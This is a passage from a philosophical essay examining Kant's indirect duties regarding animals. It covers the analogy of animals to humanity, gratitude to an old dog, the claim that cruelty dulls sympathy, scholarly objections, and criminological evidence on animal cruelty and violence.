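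Timmermann presses the same doubt using Kant's other indirect duties. In the *Groundwork* (4:399) Kant says that securing one's own happiness is a duty, at least indirectly, because a person in misery is easily tempted to do wrong. In 1797 he says much the same about acquiring wealth (6:388) and cultivating compassionate feelings (6:457). Being comfortable or well off is not morally good in itself, and we ought to see to these things only because they happen to make it easier to do our duty. Timmermann argues that these are "duties" only in a manner of speaking, and he puts the decent treatment of animals in the same group. On this view, feeding a horse properly is good as a way of looking after one's own character, and we would have no duty to do it if neglecting the horse left our character unharmed.

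Timmermann argues against the Kant scholars Onora O'Neill and Lara Denis. O'Neill wrote in 1998 that indirect duties are "real duties that bind all who are capable of having duties", and Denis in 2000 called duties regarding animals "genuine, well-grounded Kantian duties." Geismann (2016), in *Kants Moralphilosophie und die Pflichten in Ansehung der Tiere*, also holds that we have such duties, and that they include duties of right as well as duties of virtue. He bases this on human beings' status as moral subjects rather than on what animals are.

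Baranzke argues that these duties are real because they rest on the agent's dignity. In this account, the humanity in the agent's own person obliges him to take responsibility for the needs of other creatures, including needs that could not oblige him by themselves. Baranzke adds that human needs cannot oblige him by themselves either. Kant says that we cannot have a duty to a body, even a human one (6:419), and he calls cultivating compassion for human beings an indirect duty (6:457). If being indirect made a duty unreal, our duties to help people in need would be unreal too.

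This comparison proves less than Baranzke wants. At 6:457 Kant calls actively sharing in other people's fate a duty, whereas he calls cultivating the feelings that help us do it an indirect duty. A man who visits a sick neighbour fulfils a duty to the neighbour, but Kant recognises no such duty to a sick horse. Baranzke grants that our duties to people have an additional ground in the other person's dignity. But that ground makes them duties *to* someone, which is a larger difference than Baranzke allows.

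A better reason to think the duty is real is that cruelty differs from poverty or an unwritten cheque. Happiness and wealth help a person do their duty, but a person can manage without them. A poor man who resists temptation has broken no duty by being poor. Cruelty, if Kant is right about its effects, damages what the duty protects, as tearing pages out of the borrowed book would. The carter can't make up for that damage by some other means, the way the debtor can pay in cash instead of by cheque.

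A duty is also no less real because it depends on a fact about the world. We have a duty not to put arsenic in a guest's soup only because arsenic is poisonous, yet nobody would say this isn't really a duty. Timmermann could reply that our actual duty is to avoid killing the guest, and that avoiding arsenic as such has no moral importance. He says something like this about all indirect duties: we have a duty to do these things, but not under that description. He is right about the description, but he then agrees with O'Neill and Denis that the carter must put down the whip. They still disagree about the moral worth of doing so, which for Timmermann comes entirely from the carter's care for his own character.

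### Requirement or advice

Svoboda's general definition of an indirect duty helps to settle how strictly these duties bind. An agent has an indirect duty regarding one being if a direct duty he has to some being *requires* something that pertains to the first. The definition covers the book, the child and the horse, but it excludes mere advice. Going to bed early may make a man more patient with his children, but his duty to them does not require an early night if he can be patient without one.

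On the usual reading, Kant's argument amounts only to advice against cruelty to animals. Tonetto (2017), in *Kant's Concept of Indirect Duties and Environmental Ethics*, for example, takes the argument to be that such cruelty makes people more likely to fail in their duties to one another. Svoboda objects that a person could lose all sympathy and still fulfil those duties. Kant describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to suffering, yet helps others because it is his duty. He finds beneficence harder than a warm-hearted man does, but he does not fail in it. So if we owed the duty regarding animals only to other people, cruelty to animals would be risky but not forbidden. This is a serious problem for the position in the lectures. The change to a duty to oneself removes the problem, provided that we owe it to ourselves not to become like the cold man through our own cruelty.

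Svoboda thinks that we do, because we have a duty to pursue our own moral perfection. This duty requires us to aim at developing virtuous dispositions, and we cannot consistently do so while acting in ways that erode them. But Kant classes moral perfection as an imperfect duty, and section 17 comes before his discussion of imperfect duties. Svoboda answers that imperfect duties are no less obligatory than perfect ones. Kant himself says at 6:446 that the duty of moral perfection is strict in its quality and imperfect only in its degree, because human beings are too frail to complete the task. Even so, a duty of moral self-preservation fits the position of section 17 better. Someone with a duty to improve himself might argue that his generosity at other times makes up for an act of cruelty, but he cannot argue this if his duty is not to destroy the dispositions he already has.

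The wording of section 17 also favours a requirement. In both the translation Svoboda uses and the newer one Müller quotes, Kant says that cruel treatment is opposed to a human being's duty to himself, which is too strong for a piece of advice. Svoboda also relies partly on the phrase "has a duty to refrain from" cruelty, but this evidence is less secure because the newer translation has no such phrase. Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Beispiele für geschlossene/halboffene Aufgaben*, a German worksheet for schools, reprints a text with the matching words *Pflicht der Enthaltung* (duty of abstention), but the sentence is muddled. Taken literally, it says that the duty to abstain conflicts with one's duty to oneself.

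The same worksheet has pupils sort duties into direct and indirect ones and glosses these as "strong" and "weak." Kant's last sentence about animals counts against this natural but mistaken reading. He writes that gratitude to an old horse or dog belongs *indirectly* to our duty, namely with regard to these animals, but that *considered directly* it is always a duty to oneself. Both adverbs describe the same duty, which is indirect in relation to the horse and direct in relation to the man who owes it, so we cannot infer from its indirectness how strongly it binds him.

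Section 17 therefore best supports O'Neill and Denis on how strictly the duty binds. Kant describes a real duty that the carter owes to himself, and the carter may not set it aside just because no other person will suffer. Timmermann is still right that the duty depends on a fact about how cruelty affects people. Baranzke concedes that the traditional argument would give us no reason to forbid cruelty to animals if it proved to have no effect on how people treat one another, but hopes that the agent's dignity will supply a reason that does not depend on such evidence. But dignity explains only why the carter can owe himself something, not why whipping a horse violates his dignity when splitting a log does not. To explain that difference, Kant relies on the claim that cruelty dulls sympathy.

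## Animals as analogues of humanity and the old dog

For Kant, whipping a horse differs from splitting a log because horses resemble us. In the lectures of the 1770s he calls animals an *analogue of humanity* and uses this idea to explain how a man who looks after an old dog can be practising a duty he owes to people. His main example, a man who shoots his dog, is harder to explain than the whipped horse, since a clean shot need not cause the dog any pain.

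### The argument about the dog

Kant begins the passage (27:459) by claiming that animals behave in ways that correspond to human behaviour, and that we cultivate our duties to human beings when we respond to this behaviour as we should respond to its human counterpart. His example is a dog that has served its master long and faithfully. A servant who did the same would have earned a reward. Kant calls the dog's service "an analogue of merit", in the translation that *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* reprints, and concludes that the master should reward the dog too, by keeping it until it dies.

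Kant says "analogue" because the dog has no actual merit. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:227) he calls an action meritorious when a person does more than the law can compel him to do. A dog has no duties, so it cannot do more than its duty. Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, observes that we don't genuinely esteem a dog for acting like a dog, since that is its nature. Keeping the dog is therefore not something the master owes it. Kant says he should keep it because doing so supports him in his duties to human beings.

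*Kant on Our Duty to Animals* defends the psychology behind Kant's analogy. People who value loyalty in other people cannot easily treat something so similar in a dog as worthless. If someone does, we may wonder how much he values loyalty in people.

Kant adds that a master who throws out an ass or a dog that can no longer earn its keep has a small mind. He credits the Greeks with a nobler view, citing the fable of the ass and the bell of ingratitude. In the fable, which survives in several versions, a town hangs up a bell that victims of ingratitude can ring, and a worn-out animal whose master has abandoned it tugs the rope by chance. The fable fits Kant's view well because the townspeople treat the ringing as a complaint, though the animal does not know it is making one.

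Parental care, like useful service, is an animal behaviour with a human counterpart. Kant says that we love animals more as we observe them, because we see how they care for their young, and that this makes it difficult to be cruel even to a wolf, even in thought. The dog's service calls for reward. A wolf has done nothing for us to reward, but its care for its cubs calls for love, as a human mother's care would. Kant thus uses the analogy to match particular kinds of animal behaviour with particular attitudes that we ought to have towards people.

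### From reward to gratitude

In section 17 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant adds an old horse to the example and speaks of gratitude instead of reward. He says we should be grateful for the long service of such animals "just as if they were members of the household". Broadie and Pybus take "just as if" to mean that Kant still relies on the analogy, although he no longer uses the term. This seems right, because nothing else in section 17 explains why an animal's past service should matter.

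But Sargentis points out that Kant defines gratitude, at 6:454, as honouring a *person* for a benefit, and identifies the feeling involved as respect for the benefactor. Since Kant thinks only persons can arouse respect, nobody can strictly speaking be grateful to a horse. Sargentis suggests that we treat the horse as a suitable object of gratitude because it resembles us, and that doing so cultivates the respect we owe to persons.

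The comparison with the household is also less flattering than it sounds in English. According to Sargentis, who follows Müller, *Hausgenossen* in Kant's time were a lower class of rural labourers who had no house, land or animals of their own and could not use the village common. Sargentis concludes that Kant was not raising the status of animals, and was if anything stressing that our duties regarding them are indirect. The first conclusion is fair, but the second doesn't follow. A labourer, however poor, is a person to whom his employer has duties, and only the words "as if" distinguish him from the horse. His poverty does make the comparison more apt, since in old age he would have depended on the goodwill of the household he had served, much as an old horse does.

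### What Kant thought animals are

Kant did not think of animals as Cartesian machines. If he had, the analogy would have little force. Naragon's *Kant on Descartes and the Brutes* shows that he rejected that view long before the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. In lecture notes that his student Herder took in the early 1760s, Kant argues that if a howling dog is only a machine, then so is a man who speaks. Naragon suspects that this passage is partly polemical, or even Herder's own opinion, because it also includes the claim that animals think, which Kant accepts nowhere else. But Kant rejected the machine view again in 1766, in *Dreams of a Spirit-Seer*.

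His main reason is that animals act on *representations*, his general term for mental states that present something to a subject, such as seeing a bone or remembering one. In a lecture on metaphysics that Naragon quotes, Kant says that matter cannot have representations, so a dog that has them must be more than a material mechanism. Kant also credits animals with feelings and desires. Fieldhouse (2004), in *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, adds that Kant grants them reproductive imagination, the ability to call up past perceptions, which would presumably let a dog recognize its master's footsteps.

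Animals lack reason, self-consciousness and *understanding*, which for Kant is the capacity to bring perceptions under concepts. A dog can see a man at the gate and bark at him, but it cannot form the thought that he is a stranger. This is probably what Kant means when he says that the dog "cannot judge", since in his theory judgment requires concepts.

It is less clear whether Kant thought animals are conscious. Naragon finds that Kant denies it in several places and asserts it in others, and explains the conflict by noting that Kant uses the word *Bewußtsein* both for having clear representations and for being aware of one's own inner states. Naragon thinks Kant probably allowed animals the first kind of consciousness and denied them the second. We need some such reading to make sense of section 17, where Kant refers to our sympathy with animals' pain.

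Kant also denies that animals are free. Naragon concludes that Kant thought of them as machines of a spiritual kind, an idea he took from Leibniz. Their behaviour comes from perceptions and desires, but these follow one another as necessarily as the movements of a clock. On this view, a faithful dog really is attached to its master but did not choose to be faithful.

Human beings are partly animals themselves. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793, 6:26), Kant describes a "predisposition to animality" in human nature. Craig, in *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature*, lists the drives it includes: self-preservation, reproduction together with care for offspring, and the desire for company. None of them requires reason, but Kant counts the whole predisposition as good. A wolf feeding her cubs and a woman feeding her child may therefore be acting partly from the same drive,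 although the woman can also reflect on what she is doing and recognise it as a duty.

### Analogy as a likeness of relations

In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), a short introduction to his theory of knowledge, Kant defines an analogy as a perfect similarity between two *relations*, which may hold between completely dissimilar things (4:357). He rejects the common usage, in which two things are analogous when they are somewhat alike. In one of his examples, parents' love leads them to promote their children's happiness, and something unknown in God is related in the same way to the welfare of mankind. We call this unknown thing love, without claiming that it resembles any human feeling.

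The dog's loyalty has a similar structure. The dog's service is related to its master's needs as a servant's work is to his employer's, and we call whatever in the dog produces this service "loyalty".

Scholars disagree about how alike the two relations have to be. Zellini argues in *On Kant's Definition of Analogy* that they are different relations with the same formal features, against the common view that they must be identical. For example, both may be asymmetric, as "is a parent of" is, because nobody is the parent of his own parent. The dog's and the servant's relations to their master easily meet this standard, but so does a spade's relation to a gardener, since "is useful to" can run in one direction there too. Yet nobody thinks the gardener should look after a broken spade for the rest of his life. So the structure of the relation cannot by itself explain why the dog deserves better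 treatment than the spade, and Kant also needs some likeness between the dog and the servant themselves.

Kant discusses animal minds in a note in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (5:464; translated by J. H. Bernard as *Kant's Critique of Judgement*). We can picture what goes on in a beaver building a dam by comparing it with a man building a house. The man needs reason to build, but we cannot infer from this that the beaver has reason too, since it may be working by instinct. In Kant's view, we can infer that animals act on representations, because animals and humans belong to the same genus, living beings. The same method fails with God, who shares no genus with us except that of things in general.

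Kant therefore lets us use one relation to picture another quite freely, but he limits what we may infer from the analogy. We may infer from the dog's behaviour that it perceives things, wants things and feels pain, but not that it has earned anything or can place us under an obligation.

### Acting from "the same principles"

Kant appears to break this rule in the passage about the dog. In Infield's translation, he says that we have duties towards animals if their acts are analogous to human acts and "spring from the same principles". Broadie and Pybus object that animals can never meet this condition, because Kant says in the *Groundwork* (4:412) that only a rational being can act on principles. They accuse him of excluding animals from morality and then covertly readmitting them.

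The objection relies heavily on Infield's wording. Heath's translation keeps the Latin word *principium*, which can mean the source of an action as well as a rule that an agent adopts. Sargentis looks for the common source in the predisposition to animality, which fits Kant's example of the wolf because Kant counts care for offspring among the drives in that predisposition. Kant is also unlikely to have forgotten that animals lack reason, since he had denied them self-consciousness a few lines earlier in the same lecture.

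But this reply works less well for the dog than for the wolf. A servant may stay with a family partly out of an instinctive liking for company, as a dog does. His merit, however, comes from what he freely chooses to do, and the dog makes no such choice. So the instinct they share is not what makes the servant's work deserve a reward.

Broadie and Pybus think Kant resorted to the analogy because he classes both animals and hammers as things, so he cannot appeal to a difference in their moral status. If treating animals as means made us treat people as means, then treating anything as a means, even a hammer, would presumably do the same. Fieldhouse reports Tom Regan's answer that Kant forbids maltreating animals, not using them. A blind man can use a guide dog and still treat it with love. Fieldhouse replies that Regan hasn't explained what maltreatment is.

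The analogy can help to explain this. Maltreating an animal means treating it in a way that would be callous or ungrateful towards a person in the corresponding position. Nobody can be callous to a hammer, because a hammer feels nothing. Broadie and Pybus assume that rationality is the only difference that could matter, but a duty to oneself can depend on how an action affects the agent. Maltreating a dog can affect the agent differently from misusing a hammer, even if neither the dog nor the hammer has moral status.

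### Whether the analogy exploits a mistake

In Kant's view, anyone who thinks he owes his dog a comfortable old age mistakes a duty to himself for a duty to the dog, an error Kant calls an *amphiboly*. Sargentis argues that the analogy between animals and humanity causes this mistake. Because the dog's service looks like merit, its owner feels indebted to it, and people moved by feelings such as love and sympathy often overlook the difference between animals and people. Sargentis also cites Kant's remark in the *Prolegomena* (4:369) that conjectures based on analogy are tolerable only in empirical natural science, and concludes that the analogy is less helpful to moral thinking than it first appears.

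Fieldhouse uses a reading of this kind to object to Kant. She argues that if we connect animal suffering with human suffering only by mistake, we should train ourselves to stop. Kant instead leaves the mistake in place and tries to limit its effects, which Fieldhouse calls "damage control, rather than prevention." She cites a similar argument by James Skidmore, who thinks that people can shape their sympathies to fit their moral beliefs. Some people feel strong sympathy for embryos and others feel none, and Skidmore thinks we could likewise learn to reserve our sympathy for persons.

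This objection confuses the analogy with the conclusion people draw from it. For Kant, the mistake is to infer from the likeness between a horse's pain and a man's that the horse can place us under an obligation. He never says that seeing the likeness is a mistake. The carter can correct the inference and still pity his horse, because he is right that it is in pain. Skidmore's example actually supports this answer, since people who feel no sympathy for an early embryo often believe that it cannot feel anything. The carter would stop pitying a whipped horse for the same reason only if he believed that horses feel nothing, which Kant thinks is false.

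Fieldhouse's objection works better against gratitude than against pity. Pity requires only that the animal suffer, but gratitude, as Kant defines it, requires a person who has done us some good. An owner who fully accepted Kant's theory would know that his dog is not such a benefactor, and his gratitude might fade. Kant could answer that people often keep an attitude that they know doesn't literally fit its object, as when an audience weeps for a character in a play. Kant asks for something similar in religion, where we are to regard our duties as if God had commanded them. So the "as if" in section 17 need not involve confusion, though Kant doesn't explain why someone who is already grateful to people should need to practise on a dog.

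We also cannot determine from the analogy alone which likenesses matter. If a dog's service is an analogue of merit, its bite should be an analogue of assault, but Kant doesn't suggest that the dog deserves punishment. Baiting a trap is a little like lying. Timmermann accepts that we mislead animals in this way, but holds that what matters morally is the harm we do when we catch them. Kant could say that only likenesses that call on good dispositions, such as gratitude and parental love, interest him. But then he must already know which dispositions are worth preserving, and we can use the analogy only to identify where animals give us occasion to exercise them.

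Sargentis reports a more general objection by the German philosopher Ursula Wolf, who thinks Kant must choose between strictly separating humans from animals and drawing an analogy between them. Our treatment of animals could affect our treatment of people only if the two were extensively alike, and then it is hard to see why we shouldn't also have direct duties to animals. Kant can accept the likeness without accepting the duties, because animals may be similar enough to us to engage our feelings while lacking the reason that, in his view, a being needs in order to obligate anyone. But he then has to set aside much of that similarity, since he lets an animal's attachment to its owner and care for its young influence how we treat it only because of what our response does to us.

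### Why killing a faithful dog is ungrateful

Kant's prohibition of cruelty cannot explain what is wrong with shooting the old dog. He permits people to kill animals quickly and without torment, and a good shot meets those conditions. But many people would still think badly of a man who had his dog shot as soon as it stopped being useful. Timmermann suggests that the act may be ungrateful rather than cruel, and that we can plausibly explain this ingratitude by analogy with how we should treat people.

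A farmer might have two dogs of the same age and health, one that has guarded his farm for ten years and a stray that he took in yesterday. If he shoots both painlessly, they suffer equally little and lose the same amount of life. If shooting the first is still worse, the reason must involve its ten years of service. A theory based only on the animals' pain and remaining years cannot explain the difference, but Kant can say that the farmer is treating long service in a way he must never treat it in a person.

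Timmermann gives the analogy a smaller role than Kant does. He has already argued that animal pain matters directly, so he needs the analogy only for cases where pain is not the issue. For Kant, the whole case for keeping the dog depends on the analogy and on what ingratitude does to the farmer.

A critic could explain the difference between the two dogs more simply by saying that the farmer owes something to the first one because of the years they have spent together. Many owners would say the same. Kant would answer that they have fallen into the amphiboly, but this depends on his argument that only persons can be owed anything. The example is compatible with either explanation.

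## How cruelty to animals is supposed to damage the agent

Kant objects to cruelty to animals because of its effect on the feelings of the person who is cruel, and he gives his whole reason in one sentence of section 17. In the translation that Baranzke quotes, cruelty "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering" and gradually uproots a natural predisposition that is useful in his moral relations with other people. This reason applies even to a carter who whips a horse he hired that morning, a case that gratitude for long service cannot explain.

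### From the horse to other people

Kant's sentence combines several claims, and he needs one more to reach the conclusion that the carter has a duty.

| Claim | Kind | Where Kant makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty to an animal dulls the agent's feeling for its pain | Empirical | Section 17 |
| This weakens a natural disposition to share the feelings of others | Empirical | Section 17 |
| The same disposition helps the agent to treat people well | Empirical | Section 17 |
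| The cruel agent therefore comes to treat people worse | Empirical | The lectures, and by implication section 17 |
| The agent owes it to himself not to destroy a disposition that helps him act morally | Moral | Assumed in section 17 |

The empirical claims together make up the *sympathy premise*: cruelty to animals weakens the agent's sympathy and so worsens his treatment of people. Kant also needs the moral claim in the last row, which no evidence about hardened carters could establish. He cannot rely on the moral claim alone, because it does not show that whipping horses damages the agent.

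The sympathy premise assumes that our feeling for horses and our feeling for people come from a single disposition. If we had a separate capacity for each, the carter could lose his feeling for horses and keep his feeling for people. Kant does not defend this assumption in section 17, but his later discussion of sympathy (6:456–457) makes it fairly plausible. There he distinguishes the *will* to share in other people's feelings, which is free, from a *receptivity* to joy and pain that nature gives us. He compares this receptivity to the spread of warmth or infectious disease among people who live close together. Someone who hears a scream winces before he has worked out who or what is screaming. If cruelty to animals blunts that reaction, it will probably blunt his reaction to human screams too.

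Kant values this receptivity because it can move us to do what the thought of duty alone might not. Müller calls the duty to cultivate it doubly indirect, because the carter keeps his sympathy alive so that he can act on it, and acts on it to promote other people's happiness, which is his direct duty. Müller also points out that a loss of sympathy need not lead to cruelty and could instead make the carter more miserly or arrogant. So the sympathy premise could be true even if people who are cruel to animals committed no more violent crimes than anyone else.

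### Hogarth, Leibniz and the English jury

In his lectures of the 1770s, Kant says that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too. He illustrates this with *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), a series of engravings by the English artist William Hogarth. As Kant describes them, a child pinches the tail of a dog or cat, then a grown man runs over a child with his cart, and the cruelty ends in murder. He recommends the series as a lesson for children.

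DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, an entry by a German reference centre for bioethics, names the main character as Tom Nero. Nero begins by tormenting animals, commits a murder and is hanged, and anatomists then dissect his body. Kant's summary is neater than Hogarth's story. In the second engraving Nero beats his collapsed horse, but the cart that crushes a child belongs to another man, who has fallen asleep. Hogarth also surrounds the young Nero with other boys tormenting animals, so a viewer could just as well blame the neighbourhood he grew up in. Since Hogarth made Nero up, the engravings can show how cruelty might develop but are not evidence that it does.

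Kant's example of kindness is the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who examined a tiny worm and then put it back on the tree with its leaf, unharmed. Kant comments that a humane man would naturally be sorry to destroy such a creature for no reason, and that tender feelings towards animals develop humane feelings towards people. The story fits this second claim only loosely, because Leibniz was presumably humane before he picked up the worm. It better supports another remark in the same passage, that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals. But Kant needs cruelty to be a cause of a bad heart, because if it were only a sign of one, a man would not improve his heart by giving up cruelty.

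Kant also tells his students that in England butchers and doctors do not sit on juries, because being used to the sight of death has hardened them. The claim about butchers was an old one, which John Locke had repeated in *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693). For surgeons, at least, there was another explanation, since a statute of Henry VIII had excused them from jury service as a privilege.

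Even if Kant's explanation were right, it would concern something other than cruelty. A doctor who has watched many patients die has not been cruel to any of them. If being around death is enough to harden people, then humane slaughter, which Kant permits, also endangers the butcher's character. In 1797 Kant also gives almost the opposite advice, saying that we should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons, because the painful feelings we have there help keep our sympathy alive (6:457). These remarks are compatible if the effect depends on how a person responds to the suffering he sees. A visitor who lets it move him exercises his sympathy, whereas someone who has to ignore suffering to do his work may gradually lose his sympathy. The carter who whips a horse for amusement is worse placed than either, since he causes the pain he ignores.

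### People whom cruelty does not change

Suppose a nurse torments frogs every Sunday but remains just as patient with the people in her care. If her cruelty is wrong only because it damages her sympathy, and her sympathy is undamaged, then she seems to have done nothing wrong.

Camenzind replies that the objection that Kant relies on fragile psychological claims applies only to his lectures. Once Kant makes this a duty to oneself, he no longer needs the claim that the cruel agent will go on to mistreat people. But he still needs the psychological claim that cruelty dulls sympathy, and the nurse's sympathy is by hypothesis undamaged.

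The word "gradually" gives Kant a better reply, because a disposition that wears away slowly may seem undamaged for years. He also doubts that people can reliably judge their own character, and says at 6:447 that the depths of the human heart are unfathomable. So the nurse cannot be sure that she is immune. Speed limits apply even to drivers who are sure they can drive fast safely, for much the same reason.

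This reply handles the case of the nurse better than it handles two others. In the first, a man with an hour to live spends it torturing his dog, which leaves him almost no time to become callous. In the second, a man has no sympathy for cruelty to destroy. If he could acquire some, Kant could say that his cruelty prevents him from doing so. If he can't, the argument gives him no reason to stop, even though the victims of such people most need protection.

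The reply also misdescribes what the nurse does wrong. It treats her as someone who risks her own health, as she would by refusing a vaccination. Most people would think what she does to the frogs is worse than reckless. Timmermann remarks that because indirect duties depend on effects, they bring into Kant's ethics an element of consequentialism, the view that results decide what is right.

### If cruelty made people kinder

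An argument from effects could also support cruelty if the effects were different. Allen Wood, whom Timmermann quotes, imagines that by some quirk of psychology, venting our aggression on animals made us gentler with people. Kant's argument would then apparently give us a duty to torture puppies and kittens.

Timmermann thinks Kant seems to be right about human psychology as things are, and that people who maltreat animals are more likely to treat other people badly. But Wood is asking whether Kant has the right *reason* for condemning cruelty, not claiming that torturing animals actually makes people kinder to humans. It counts against a reason if, in slightly different circumstances, it would justify torturing kittens.

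A defender of Kant can weaken Wood's conclusion a little. The duty in section 17 prohibits us from destroying a useful disposition, but it does not require us to strengthen that disposition by every available means. Kant thinks we should cultivate sympathy, but he leaves us latitude about how to do it. Someone in Wood's imaginary world could visit the sick instead of torturing kittens, so torture would become a duty only if nothing else worked. But it would still be a permissible method of self-improvement, which is enough for Wood's argument.

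A less fanciful version of the objection involves a lonely man who gives his cat the attention he would otherwise have given his neighbours. If his fondness for the cat is making him colder towards people, the argument from the lectures seems to imply that he should care less about the cat. Kant could reasonably answer that he should instead give more attention to his neighbours. But if the man cannot attend to both, Kant has to put the neighbours first, and the sympathy premise gives no reason to favour the cat.

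### Why animals and not hammers

While Wood worries that Kant's argument could require cruelty, Broadie and Pybus object that it forbids far too much. They argue that if using animals as means led us to use people as means, so would using a hammer, and Kant would have to forbid us to use anything as a means. They call this absurd and point out that it contradicts his imperative of skill, which requires anyone who wants an end to take the means to it.

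Regan first answered in 1976 that Kant forbids maltreating animals but not using them. Broadie and Pybus's 1978 rejoinder, *Kant and the Maltreatment of Animals*, restates the view Regan ascribes to Kant, that in maltreating an animal we treat, or risk treating, rationality in ourselves or others as a mere means.

Regan's answer depends on whether Kant can explain what it is to maltreat a mere thing. His *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) offers an explanation. Kant thinks animals have only relative value, so Regan suggests that we maltreat them when we reduce their value as means for human beings. He compares this to a child smashing his own creations in a rage. Nobody owes the broken objects anything, but adults have reason to stop the habit early because the child may come to attack people.

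This makes Kant consistent but gives a poor account of maltreatment. A farmer who force-feeds a goose raises its value to people who like foie gras. A trainer who retires a racehorse early lowers its value as a means but does it no harm. If the carter's horse is going to the slaughterhouse tomorrow, whipping it today makes little difference to its usefulness to anyone.

Kant's argument is stronger if it relies on the animal's pain, since section 17 is about our shared feeling of an animal's suffering, and a hammer cannot suffer.

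In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why killing animals would make someone more likely to harm people, if it is all right to do anything to animals and the person keeps the line between animals and people clearly in mind. He asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. He also argues that someone who enjoys hitting a baseball is not tempted to hit heads, because he knows the difference. Nozick grants that whether killing animals has this effect is an empirical question, but he finds it puzzling that it would among people who can draw distinctions and act on them.

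Kant's account of receptivity suggests an answer. A man who torments a cat has to get used to its screams, whereas a batter has no reaction to the ball that he must learn to ignore. Knowing that the cat is not a person does not make its screams less distressing, so it may not protect the man from the effects of getting used to them. This explanation works better for cruelty than for killing, since someone who kills an animal instantly has little suffering to ignore. If butchers were as gentle as everyone else, that would undermine Kant's remark about juries but not his objection to cruelty.

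Nozick's objection still has some force. Surgeons cut into people at work and can still be tender with their children at home, so people can evidently suspend a reaction in one setting without losing it everywhere. A man who sharply separates animals from people might do the same. But the surgeon has a good reason to ignore his own distress, because he is helping the patient, and a man who torments a cat for fun has no such reason. Whether this difference affects how far callousness spreads is an empirical question.

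### Cruelty as contempt for one's own humanity

All these objections apply to a *causal* reading, on which cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the agent's dispositions. Kahn reads Kant this way and traces our duties regarding animals to a psychological fact. On an *expressive* reading, the cruel act shows contempt for the agent's own humanity, whatever its effects. Cholbi covers both readings in *A direct Kantian duty to animals* when he says that for Kant mistreating animals "exemplifies, or encourages the development of, bad moral character".

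Kant gives the expressive reading some support. In Infield's translation of the lectures, he calls shooting the old dog "inhuman" as well as damaging, and in the 1793–94 course he says that tormenting animals demeans us. Broadie and Pybus also find in Kant, alongside the causal claim, the idea that a cruel person uses his own rational nature as a means. The carter who whips for fun is using his capacity to set ends to serve an urge to hurt. Kant's placement of section 17 among the perfect duties to oneself also fits this reading. The main evidence against it is that the reason Kant gives in section 17 appeals to an effect of cruelty, the dulling of sympathy.

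If we adopt the expressive reading anyway, most of the difficulties disappear. The nurse shows contempt for her own humanity every Sunday, however kind she is during the week, and the dying man does the same in his last hour. Wood's quirk of psychology makes no difference either. Kant would not let a man lie just because it would make him more honest later, and he could reject therapeutic cruelty for the same reason.

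It is hard to explain why whipping a horse shows contempt for one's own humanity when beating a carpet does not. The obvious answer is that the horse is in pain and its driver doesn't care. If his indifference is contemptible because the horse's pain matters, then the pain itself counts against the whipping, regardless of anything about the driver. Camenzind insists that for Kant, animals' interests and feelings have no such weight.

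A defender of Kant could argue that the carter shows contempt only for himself. His sympathy is part of the nature that supports his moral life, and he overrides it for amusement when he whips the horse. A surgeon also overrides his sympathy without showing contempt for himself, but the defender can reply that the surgeon has a good purpose. Yet a man who laughs at a character's misfortunes in a farce may also stifle his sympathy for a trivial purpose, and this hardly degrades him. The farce differs from the whipping in that nobody is really suffering. And a carter who felt no sympathy would have nothing to override, so this defense does not cover the earlier case of the man without sympathy.

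The carter's act may also be wrong as a symbol. A man who spits on his mother's photograph shows contempt for her, although the photograph has no interests. The horse's pain resembles human pain, so someone who enjoys it may be showing contempt for suffering human beings, himself included. This explains how an act can be cruel in spirit even if the animal's pain has no weight of its own. But it implies that whipping a lifelike doll with the same attitude would be just as bad. Most people would say that whipping the doll is less serious because the doll feels nothing, which means they count the horse's pain as more than a symbol.

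We can therefore classify an act as cruel without giving the animal's pain direct weight, since cruelty involves an attitude to pain that the agent believes the animal feels. Explaining why that attitude is a vice is much harder if the pain does not matter. On the expressive reading, we probably have to accept that an animal's pain is a reason not to cause it. This does not by itself mean that we owe the animal anything, because the carter's duty to respond to such reasons could be a duty to himself about the horse. But Kant would have to give up the claim that animals matter only relative to persons.

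Timmermann openly concedes that deliberately inflicted pain has direct moral weight, whether the victim is a dog whose tail someone twists or a person whose toe someone steps on, though he does not think the two acts are morally equivalent in every respect. He still accepts Kant's causal argument that people who disregard the interests of animals may end up disregarding those of human beings, but for him this is an additional reason to treat animals decently, not the basis of the duty.

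## The evidence linking cruelty to animals with violence to people

Kant offered little evidence for the sympathy premise. Psychiatrists began to test a similar idea in the 1960s, and criminologists later took it up. They have repeatedly found that people who abuse animals commit more crimes, including violent crimes, than other people do. But this finding has several possible explanations, and only one would support Kant's premise.

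Kant's premise holds only if cruelty to animals comes first, weakens the person's sympathy, and makes other people suffer as a result. The closest modern counterpart is the *violence graduation hypothesis*, which holds that people start with animals and move on to human victims. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions*, a 2020 study of Detroit, describes it as the idea that young offenders practise on animals and become desensitised. The hypothesis is narrower than Kant's premise because it concerns only violence, and people can lose sympathy without becoming violent.

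A boy whose father beats him may learn to hurt the dog and, years later, his own wife. The violent home is a *common cause* of both, and keeping the boy away from the dog would not protect his wife. Or cruelty may be one of many things that antisocial people do, along with stealing, fighting and selling drugs. Criminologists call this the *deviance generalisation hypothesis*. It is compatible with a common cause, since a violent home may produce all of this behaviour. Walters (2024), in *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship*, also considers whether an "antecedent lifestyle" might explain the connection.

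| Explanation | What comes first | What else the person does | Effect of preventing only the cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's premise | Cruelty | Anything that sympathy would have held back | He treats people better |
| Violence graduation | Cruelty | Mainly violence | He is less violent |
| Common cause | Either | Whatever the cause produces | None |
| General antisocial conduct | Either | Crimes of every kind | None |

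### Macdonald's three warning signs

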